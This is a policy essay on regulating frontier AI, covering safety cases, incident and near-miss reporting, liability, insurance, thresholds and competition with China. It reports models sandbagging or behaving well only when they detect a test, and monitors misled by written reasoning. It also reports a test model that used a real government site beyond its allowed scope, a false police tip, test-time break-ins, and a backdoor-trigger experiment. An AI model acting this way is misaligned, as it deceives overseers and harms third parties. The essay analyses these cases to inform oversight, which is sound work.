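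The survey separates problems that scientists have not solved from good practices that companies have failed to adopt. A law can do little about the unsolved problems, but it could already require developers to list possible misuses.

### When a good test result misleads

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. It could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and this would weaken an inability argument. It could also behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched, which would undermine the claim that it doesn't attack systems on its own.

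A passing test result can be much weaker evidence for a safety case if some models recognize the test. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous tendency and a test catches it 90% of the time. A model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well, that chance rises to about 5.8%, but a reviewer sees the same passing result.

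Test results are harder to apply to real use if a model mistakes either one for the other. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 attack, the model's behavior hardly changed until it had unambiguous proof that its targets were real, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

Developers have some ways to get better evidence. OpenAI has let some outside testers read models' written reasoning, where signs of sandbagging may be visible even if the answers look normal, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But written reasoning can also mislead, as it did the monitors that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 attack. OpenAI also replays records of real coding sessions, which may look less artificial to a model than invented tests.

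Some evidence does not depend on the model's honesty. An inspector can check a locked server room or time how long staff take to stop a planted attack. A filter that runs separately from the model is also fairly easy to test. Claims about what a model would choose to do are much harder to establish, so a safety case for a dangerous model should not depend on them alone. If Model M's developer could not be sure that the model would leave outside systems alone, the developer could restrict the model's access to them and monitor what it did.

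### Writing, publishing and acceptance

A law could require developers to write a safety case, to publish it as well, or to do both and have it accepted before release.

| Duty | What it adds to safety | What it adds to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Write a case | The developer has to look for gaps in its own reasoning | Little, if the work happens during development |
| Publish it | Outsiders can find errors and compare developers | Time to remove details that would help attackers |
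| Have it accepted | An authority can refuse a weak argument before release | The review, plus any time needed to repair the case |

Writing a safety case costs little compared with holding back a model. Twenty specialists who cost $300,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million for three months. Developers already do some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process to assess the severe risks covered by California's law and the EU's AI Act, and the EU Code's model report already comes close to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn how to judge cases by collecting them before they have the power to block a release. After an accident, a court could use the case to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

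The obvious weakness is that a company could write a poor safety case, approve it and launch the model anyway. Publishing the case makes this more embarrassing, because independent researchers might notice that a claim rests on an outdated test or that two safeguards depend on the same service. As with other disclosure duties, developers would be tempted to write vaguely and would have to withhold details useful to attackers. The public version should still include the main claim, its limits, the kinds of evidence and the conditions under which the case would no longer hold.

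Such a document could have helped in June. If Anthropic had stated in its safety case for Fable 5 that only a jailbreak offering more help than older models would invalidate the case, its comparison with those models would have directly addressed whether the case still held. Officials could still have disputed the evidence or argued that the condition was too weak, but they would have had to say which claim had failed.

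Requiring acceptance of the safety case adds the most safety, because it does not depend on a developer's willingness to stop, but it also adds the most delay. If a model's release would bring $2 billion in benefits a month (an invented figure), a 30-day review that starts when the model is otherwise ready would cost about $2 billion. If reviewers checked security and isolation during training and needed only 10 more days at the end, the delay would cost about $0.7 billion.

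Whether a legal decision can rest on a safety case depends on the claim being made. Regulators could already judge a narrow claim about theft, isolation or response times if the law set a limit and a competent outsider had tried to disprove the claim. The available evidence can't settle a broad claim that a model will never cause a catastrophe, so an official who accepted or rejected it would be guessing. When the authority refuses a case, it should name the claim that failed and the evidence needed to support it. The developer would then know what to do next, and a court hearing an appeal could examine a specific reason for the refusal.

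A sensible law would require every frontier developer to write a safety case and publish a summary. It would require acceptance of the case only for models that reach a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical," where the inability argument has failed and the public depends on safeguards. Most releases would then face no extra wait, and the few reviewers could spend their time on the models most likely to do serious damage.

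## What can be done once a model is in use?

If regulators reviewed safety cases only for the most dangerous models, most other models would go on sale without outside approval. Even a careful review misses faults. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who warned that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough." He wants lawmakers to add reports of harm from actual use.

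### From monitoring to recall

Monitoring is the mildest tool. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it, search the records for attacks and close accounts. A duty to report incidents is slightly stricter, because the developer must tell an authority what went wrong, though the developer still chooses the remedy.

A corrective order requires a company to fix a fault in its product by a deadline, while the product stays on sale. The regulator names the fault and specifies what evidence of a repair it will accept. Regulators have already used this approach with software in cars. In December 2023, after an investigation by the US road safety agency, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the fix over the internet, so nobody had to return a car. Four months later, the agency opened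 an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. An order to an AI developer should therefore require it to test its repair by repeating the attack that exposed the fault, along with variations that the regulator has kept secret.

If a repair will take time, the regulator can limit particular functions or users, for example by blocking security work for everyone except verified professionals. A suspension switches the whole model off until the developer meets certain conditions, and a recall withdraws it for good. Fines and liability give the developer a reason to obey orders and prevent further failures.

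Most of these tools depend on the developer's control of the servers.

| Tool | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Works, though monitors miss some misuse | Hosting companies can monitor only their own servers |
| Incident reports | The developer can report what it sees | Authorities depend on victims, researchers and hosts |
| Corrective order | The developer can repair the model for everyone | The developer can publish a better version, but people can keep the old one |
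| Limits on functions or users | Work as well as the filters and identity checks do | People can remove the filters |
| Suspension | Takes effect within hours | Stops only official downloads and hosted copies |
| Recall | Works unless someone has stolen the weights | Fails |
| Fines and liability | Work if the authority or victim can prove the case | Can reach a developer with assets, but cannot retrieve the model |

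The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so many people use them through hosting companies. A government can order those companies to filter a model or drop it. That would stop much casual misuse, but not an attacker with enough hardware of their own.

### What developers must report, and how fast

The table compares three sets of reporting duties with Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The EU and California entries follow Kodama and Chen, and the New York entry also draws on Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

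| Rules | What to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | European AI Office | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | | 5 days |
| | A death | | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to stolen weights; a catastrophe as the law defines it; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
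| | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents, similar to California's | The state | 72 hours |
| Warner's bill | Events that materially raise the risk of harm (voluntary) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No deadline |

Illinois has also enacted a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reports that a separate House bill would allow seven days and require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious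 incidents within 48 hours.

A fast deadline works best for a short report. California requires only the incident's date, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. That is enough to raise an alarm but doesn't explain the cause. The EU Code also requires the developer to investigate, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that, including the root cause and any corrective measures. The best system would combine New York's deadline with the EU's follow-up.

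California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it does not speed up discovery. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline could have saved a few days at most. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require monitoring and tests of how well it works.

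The definitions also leave out much of what happened in 2026. Anthropic's break-ins killed nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and, by the company's account, involved no attempt at concealment, so California probably did not require a report. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might cover them, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing.

It is also unclear what California will do with the reports it gets. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't specify the consequences of a report and that the public might never see one. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California. New York exempts its reports from public records law. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the public should at least learn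 how many reports arrived, what kinds of failure they described and whether anyone acted on them.

### Near misses

While testing a model between May and August 2026, Anthropic asked it to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Hoefer writes that in October a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance on preparing for them.

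The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's restrictions. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one. Near-misses are useful to study because they are much more common than disasters, and the same weakness often causes both.

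Aviation learned from a crash that airlines need to warn each other about near misses. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines.

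The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA generally waives any fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the past five years cannot use it. The program now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

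Developers are less likely to report a near miss if they can be punished for it. Suppose a near miss breaks a rule that carries a $1 million fine, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the regulator would find out without its help. Staying silent costs the developer $50,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. If reporting protects the developer from the fine, it becomes the cheaper choice.

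Denmark provides some evidence that people report more safety problems when they are protected from punishment. In 2001, it made reports by aviation staff confidential and shielded those who filed them from penalties. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The new law also made reporting compulsory, so the protections don't explain the whole increase.

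Sen. Mark Warner's bill borrows only part of the aviation reporting system, which his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes as the model for the bill's voluntary reporting. NIST would keep submissions confidential and remove the names of those affected from a public database, unless they agreed to be named. But the reporting provisions don't protect a developer from enforcement for what it reports. Hoefer notes that a candid report can also help anyone suing the company, because it can show what engineers knew and when.

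Removing names from reports may not be enough to hide their source in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but there are only about five American frontier developers, and a few technical details could identify one of them. A law would need to protect reports even when everyone can guess who filed them. It could waive fines for a near miss that the developer reported promptly and fixed, while leaving victims free to sue if harm occurred. Employees who report to the government would also need protection from their employers.

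The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, wants the reporting of near misses to stay voluntary because broad compulsory reporting might discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That makes sense for false alarms and minor faults, but it is less convincing when a model escapes a test environment. The Danish combination of compulsory reporting and protection would fit that case better.

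### Making the developer pay

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $5 million filter would halve that chance. The filter prevents $10 million of damage on average, so a developer that expects to pay for all the damage will buy it even if no rule requires it.

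If victims can prove their case only 30% of the time, the filter saves the developer just $3 million on average, so it no longer pays for itself. Proof is hard to get in AI cases. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may not know that the hackers used a model, let alone which one. If it finds out, the developer can argue that the hackers would have succeeded anyway or that the hospital neglected its security. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and may treat a criminal's act as the real cause.

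Liability also falls short when the damage exceeds a company's assets. A 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 billion. But a company with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Payment also can't bring back people who died in a pandemic.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, because some catastrophes would do more damage than anyone could pay for. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe, with $1 trillion in damage, and a 10% chance of causing a related accident with $100 million in damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. To make the developer take that cost into account,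 a court would have to add $10 billion to the developer's damages for the smaller accident, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion.

That would be 100 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so Weil's method would probably need new legislation. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened.

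The law is changing faster in Europe than in the United States. A revised EU Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims don't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the product was likely defective or likely caused the damage, a court can presume so. The directive compensates only people, so a business could not use it to recover its losses if a model broke into its systems. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025.

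In the United States, victims rely mostly on state law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Since that month, California has barred defendants from using as a defense the claim that the AI acted autonomously.

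Two bills in Congress would move liability law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers who publish technical information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

### Insurance and a duty of care

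Compulsory insurance would make money available for victims even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge more for weak ones. The closest precedent is nuclear power. Each American reactor site must carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. In return, federal law caps the owners' liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the cap.

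Insurers know far less about AI than about reactors. They have few past losses on which to base prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Compulsory insurance would amount to a ban if nobody would sell the required cover. A government could start by requiring an amount of cover that insurers will offer, and add a shared fund, paid for by developers, for losses above that amount. Better incident reports would also help insurers set prices, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out.

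Another weakness is that a developer may owe no legal duty to people who never used its model. A statutory duty of care, like the one in the Senate draft that Stan described, would address this. A court could apply it to a danger that no detailed rule covers. A developer that ignored its own staff's warnings would find it hard to defend itself.

The effect of a duty of care would depend on who could enforce it. Victims would gain little if only the government could sue, but letting anyone sue might expose developers to many weak claims and to judgments made with hindsight. Courts are also slow, and a developer might replace the model several times before one ruled. A duty of care can improve how companies design later models, but it can't replace an order to fix the current one.

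### Can strong powers replace a strict gate?

A government could allow models to be released more easily if it could reliably stop their use afterward. Whether it should depends mostly on how much damage occurs before anyone notices and whether people can repair it.

In the first case, an updated coding assistant deletes a customer's files by mistake in one of every 10,000 sessions. With 10 million sessions a day, this happens 1,000 times daily. Customers complain at once, and each spends about $200 worth of time restoring files from a backup. If the developer returns everyone to the old version within two days, the damage comes to $400,000, which the developer can repay in full. Delaying the update by even one day would cost about $67 million, based on the invented benefit of $2 billion a month used earlier. A test of 3,000 sessions would have had only a 26% chance of revealing the fault.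 Monitoring, a quick correction and compensation work better here than requiring a check before release.

In the second case, one in every billion sessions with a model gives someone real help with making a dangerous virus, which happens about once every 100 days. The user looks like a student, so no monitor reacts, and the first sign may be an outbreak a year later. If 1% of these users went on to cause a pandemic that did $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be about $36 billion a year, more than the model's $24 billion in benefits. Switching the model off within a minute of the outbreak would not undo the help it had already given. The protection has to come before release, from filters that hold up under attack and closed tests of the model's abilities.

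The same model can pose both reversible and irreversible dangers, so its developer could release ordinary functions after a light check and require a strict one for functions that could assist dangerous biology. Hacking falls in between, because a website that goes down for an afternoon can be restored, but stolen medical records can't be made secret again.

To make these powers work in practice, a regulator also needs staff on call, access to the developer's records and regular drills in which the developer switches a function off. Officials may hesitate to use even a well-tested power once hospitals and businesses depend on the model. Narrow limits make hesitation less likely because most customers can keep working. Warner's bill relies on a weaker threat, daily fines for withholding a model from government testers. A developer could avoid the fines by withdrawing the model and providing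 access within seven days of a notice. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill would not force the developer to fix what the tests found.

### Rules that tighten, relax and expire

Some rules could change without a new decision by officials or legislators. For example, a regulator could restrict a function automatically if a model caused five or more serious incidents in a month. The regulator would have to choose the threshold carefully, because incident counts vary by chance. An acceptable model that averages two incidents a month would still trigger the rule in about 5% of months. A worse model that averages six would trigger it in the first month about 71% of the time and within two months about 92% of the time. The regulator could lift the restriction after, say, three months with no more than two incidents each. Setting a lower threshold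 for lifting the restriction than for imposing it keeps the restriction from switching on and off constantly.

A rule triggered by the number of reported incidents could reward a developer that never looked for them. Near-miss reports are especially unsuitable as a trigger, because a rise may only mean that staff have become more honest. A better trigger would be the share of planted test attacks that a developer's monitors miss. For rare and permanent harms, any incident count will stay at zero until it is too late, so the trigger should be a test result.

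*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system for models that companies use internally, based on rules that make banks hold more capital when lending grows quickly. One of its measures multiplies a model's training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. If a company connected a model to more systems and its reach score rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the measure would double. The company would then have to add protections such as stronger isolation, more audits or slower deployment. The requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed. A dangerous test result could tighten them immediately.

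This would give companies a reason to invest in safety before a crisis, and they would know the consequences in advance. But nobody knows whether doubling Mehta's measure doubles the danger, and developers would supply much of the data used to calculate it. Bank capital rules also understated risk before the 2008 crisis, when banks held huge amounts of mortgage securities that the rules treated as nearly safe.

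A law can also set its own expiry date. The June draft of the House bill would have ended both its override of state laws and CAISI's powers after three years, according to Roll Call. An expiry date makes legislators review the evidence, which is useful when a compute threshold or a list of tests may soon be out of date. But a law can also lapse because Congress is busy or divided. In 2015, Congress protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It let that protection expire on September 30, 2025, amid a budget dispute, and did not restore it until November.

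Legislators can reduce this danger by choosing which parts of a law expire. The states can fill the gap if a federal law's limits on them expire, but if a duty to report incidents expires, the government loses the evidence it would need to decide whether to renew the law. Congress could make the reporting duty permanent and put expiry dates on the numerical thresholds, keeping the old numbers in force until officials publish new ones.

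## Do these rules slow research, favor large firms or push development abroad?

Critics of frontier AI laws argue that the laws will slow research, protect the largest companies from competition and help China catch up. The effects depend on the type of rule, since requiring a permit for training can stop an experiment, while requiring reports mainly takes up staff time. Few of these effects have been measured, and the best-known measurement concerns a privacy law.

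### Research on either side of the gate

A rule that applies only at release lets a developer keep training models, studying them and publishing what it learns. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California's SB 53 applies mostly at release. A delayed release mainly holds up outside researchers, such as a university team waiting to study the newest model.

Rules on training can delay experiments. Suppose a developer runs 200 training experiments a year, 3 of them large enough to produce a frontier model. If every experiment needed a permit that took 30 days to get, the developer would wait a total of 6,000 days a year across all its projects, compared with 90 days if only the 3 largest needed one. Rules on internal use can also slow research, because a developer's staff use new models to write code and run experiments, including safety experiments.

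The Fable 5 shutdown is the clearest recent case of a control interrupting safety research. It cut off the UK's AI Security Institute during an evaluation. Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has slowed research. Studies of drug approval find delays, but that process takes years and requires far more than either law.

Research exemptions, like those for unreleased models in the EU's and China's rules, are meant to prevent such delays. A company could abuse an exemption by releasing a product to a million people as a "research preview," or by classifying a model as research for a year while its whole staff used it for commercial work.

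An exemption is harder to abuse if it depends on facts an inspector can check, such as the amount of compute, the number of people with access, whether the model can reach the internet and whether anyone pays to use it. Small experiments could then go ahead without paperwork. Large ones should still need isolation and incident reports, because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests.

Senator Mark Warner's July bill would help outside researchers more directly by giving them subsidized access to a secure test-bed at the National Security Agency, where they could study models before release, according to PolicyRisk. They would have to accept limits on what they published, which would help keep attack methods secret but make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

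### Small public versions of large models

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a rule intended to increase research. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to publish the weights of a model with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train this smaller "analog" on the same data, then teach it to imitate the larger model, a process called distillation. Anyone could then study the analog or build on it. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget.

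The idea depends on whether safety findings from small models also apply to large ones. In one experiment the proposal cites, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models behave dangerously. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, they found an internal adjustment that almost always stopped this behavior. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to less than 5%.

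Those models were only three and six times as large as the first one, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Some dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a long break-in, may not appear in a small model at all.

An analog would also be an open-weight model, so nobody could recall it. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before publication, and they suggest starting with a year of voluntary releases. That year would be a good time to find out how much an analog reveals about the developer's best model, which it would imitate. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of making such imitations without permission.

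### What compliance costs

A rule that costs every company the same amount favors large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. No official estimate appears to exist of what SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act would cost a frontier developer. The EU's Code of Practice gives no figure either, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, which cites a German government estimate for a different category, "high-risk" AI systems.

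In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart collected estimates for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked language models how many hours a company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act as it stood before legislators weakened it. The table compares these estimates with a $1 billion training run. It values an hour of work at about $100, the wage for lawyers in an official California study of privacy rules.

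| Rule | Estimate per company or system | Source of the estimate | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | 333 hours a year | Commerce Department | 0.003% |
| The same rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | Chief executive of a payments company | 0.06% to 0.08% |
| RAISE Act before amendment | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Language models | 0.01% to 0.03% |
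| EU AI Act, high-risk system | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year | Germany's Federal Statistical Office | 0.06% to start |

None of these figures measures what a frontier developer has spent. Three industry groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate was much too low, and answers from language models are little better than guesses. But even if the true cost were ten times the highest figure in the table, it would be less than 1% of the cost of the training run. Belfield quotes a forecast by Dario Amodei that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost about $1 billion and the next generation closer to $10 billion.

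*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from 2021, that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost. The Act had no rules for general-purpose models at that time. The estimate is a poor guide to frontier models, because 17% of a $1 billion training run would be $170 million.

The table leaves out audits, better security and delays. At the hypothetical benefit of $2 billion a month used earlier, a one-week delay would cost more than 500 times the highest estimate in the table. Developers therefore have much more reason to worry about slow decisions than about paperwork.

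AI companies also worry about their trade secrets. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, said that aggressive auditing could put those secrets at risk. Auditors would see valuable information, so a law should punish leaks and stop auditors from working for a competitor soon after an audit.

Paperwork is a heavier burden for a small company. For a start-up with a $20 million budget, $815,500 is about 4% of the total.

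### The missing apps

The best-known evidence that a technology law can drive out small products comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

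The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so the apps that were never launched probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, nearly as much as the number of launches. This suggests that the law prevented successful apps as well as unsuccessful ones. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

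The study has no good comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have caused the losses.

In *Response* (University of Oxford, 2022), Kollnig and Binns attribute the decline in apps to Google, which began removing outdated apps on a large scale in 2018. They point out that the total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way. This is a strong objection to the figure for disappearing apps but a weaker one to the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches in Apple's store also fell by about half. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not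 to launch one.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of rules that cover only a handful of AI developers, because the GDPR applied even to a student with a free app and reduced many developers' income by restricting targeted advertising. The study is more relevant to AI laws that would cover the thousands of start-ups building products on frontier models. As with apps, nobody can predict which of these start-ups will succeed, and those that never launched would go unnoticed.

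### Who falls under a threshold, and who escapes

Lawmakers use thresholds to spare small companies, but every kind of threshold misses some models that could be dangerous.

| Threshold | Where lawmakers use it | Who is covered | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU (10²⁵ operations) and California (10²⁶) | Developers of the largest models | Developers that train efficiently or imitate a larger model |
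| Revenue | California's stricter duties and the amended RAISE Act (both $500 million) | Established developers | A well-funded start-up with few customers |
| Spending on compute | New York's original bill ($100 million) | Any company that spends heavily on training | Developers that train cheaply |
| Tested capability | Executive Order 14409 | Any model that does well enough on the tests | Models that nobody has tested |

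California bases its rules on both compute and revenue, but even a developer with little revenue has to publish a basic report with each new frontier model, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, says the law targets OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and "a handful of others". New York's legislators agreed to replace their spending threshold with California's revenue figure, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

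A high revenue threshold helps new competitors because it exempts start-ups from duties that established companies have to meet. Large developers would gain more from a law with no threshold, or from one so complicated that only they could afford to comply.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only the leading models reach today could soon cover many ordinary ones. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training has the opposite effect, leaving too few models covered. Regulators also have no independent technical way to check the compute that developers report.

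Developers can also get around a compute threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one using a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill addressed this by covering smaller models derived from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers update the threshold's value and replace the metric when it stops working.

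### Would China gain from an American delay?

Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. A 30-day review that stopped a developer from working on its next model would use up about a seventh of that lead. A review at release would do much less damage because the developer could keep training its next model. Customers would get each model 30 days late, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The developer would lose some revenue it could have spent on research, and some customers might switch to a competitor while they waited.

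The lead may already be shorter in hacking. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes what an American developer found in September. The newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This finding makes delays look more harmful. It also means that holding back an American model gives defenders only a few months to prepare.

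China's government may care more about putting AI to use than about building the most capable model. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* describes a push to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics. If the competition is mainly about using AI, a short review of each frontier model matters less than whether ordinary companies can adopt AI cheaply.

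Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained from American models. MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns* describes a form of distillation in which developers send an American model tens of thousands of questions and train their own model on the answers. The congressional committees accuse major Chinese developers of doing this through fraudulent accounts. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. No published measurement appears to separate the effect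 of distillation from that of the companies' own research.

If distillation is as important as the official believes, a delay before release would slow Chinese developers too, because they could not query the model until it was released.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

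The committee chairs compare this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a Global Times article, cites Chinese industry experts who said the inquiry was politically motivated and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides may be right about costs, since a ban would be expensive now and replacing the models later could cost even more.

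The committees found that American companies chose these models for their price, flexibility and performance. Federal law did not require approval for American models, so strict licensing cannot explain the choice. Still, a badly designed law could make the problem worse. A 2025 bill described by Biometric Update would bar developers from releasing a covered model, including as open source, unless they took part in federal testing, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. An American company might then keep its weights private, while Chinese weights stayed free to download. Congress could reduce this risk by letting developers publish less capable models without a review.

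### Rules on sales and rules on location

A rule on sales applies to a developer wherever it is based. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Dubai, it would still have to follow the AI Act to sell its models in Germany, so it would gain little by moving. But a training permit applies where the computers are, so a developer could avoid it by training in another country. Training permits are therefore more likely than sales rules to drive development abroad, unless several countries adopt similar permits.

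Rules on sales work badly for models that are given away. Alibaba cannot switch off the copies of Qwen that Airbnb runs, and governments have no payment to block. A law may still formally apply to a foreign company that offers its weights for download, but the threat of a fine or ban is weak if the company has no local assets or sales. Rules for local hosting companies would not stop criminals such as the attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the fall of 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

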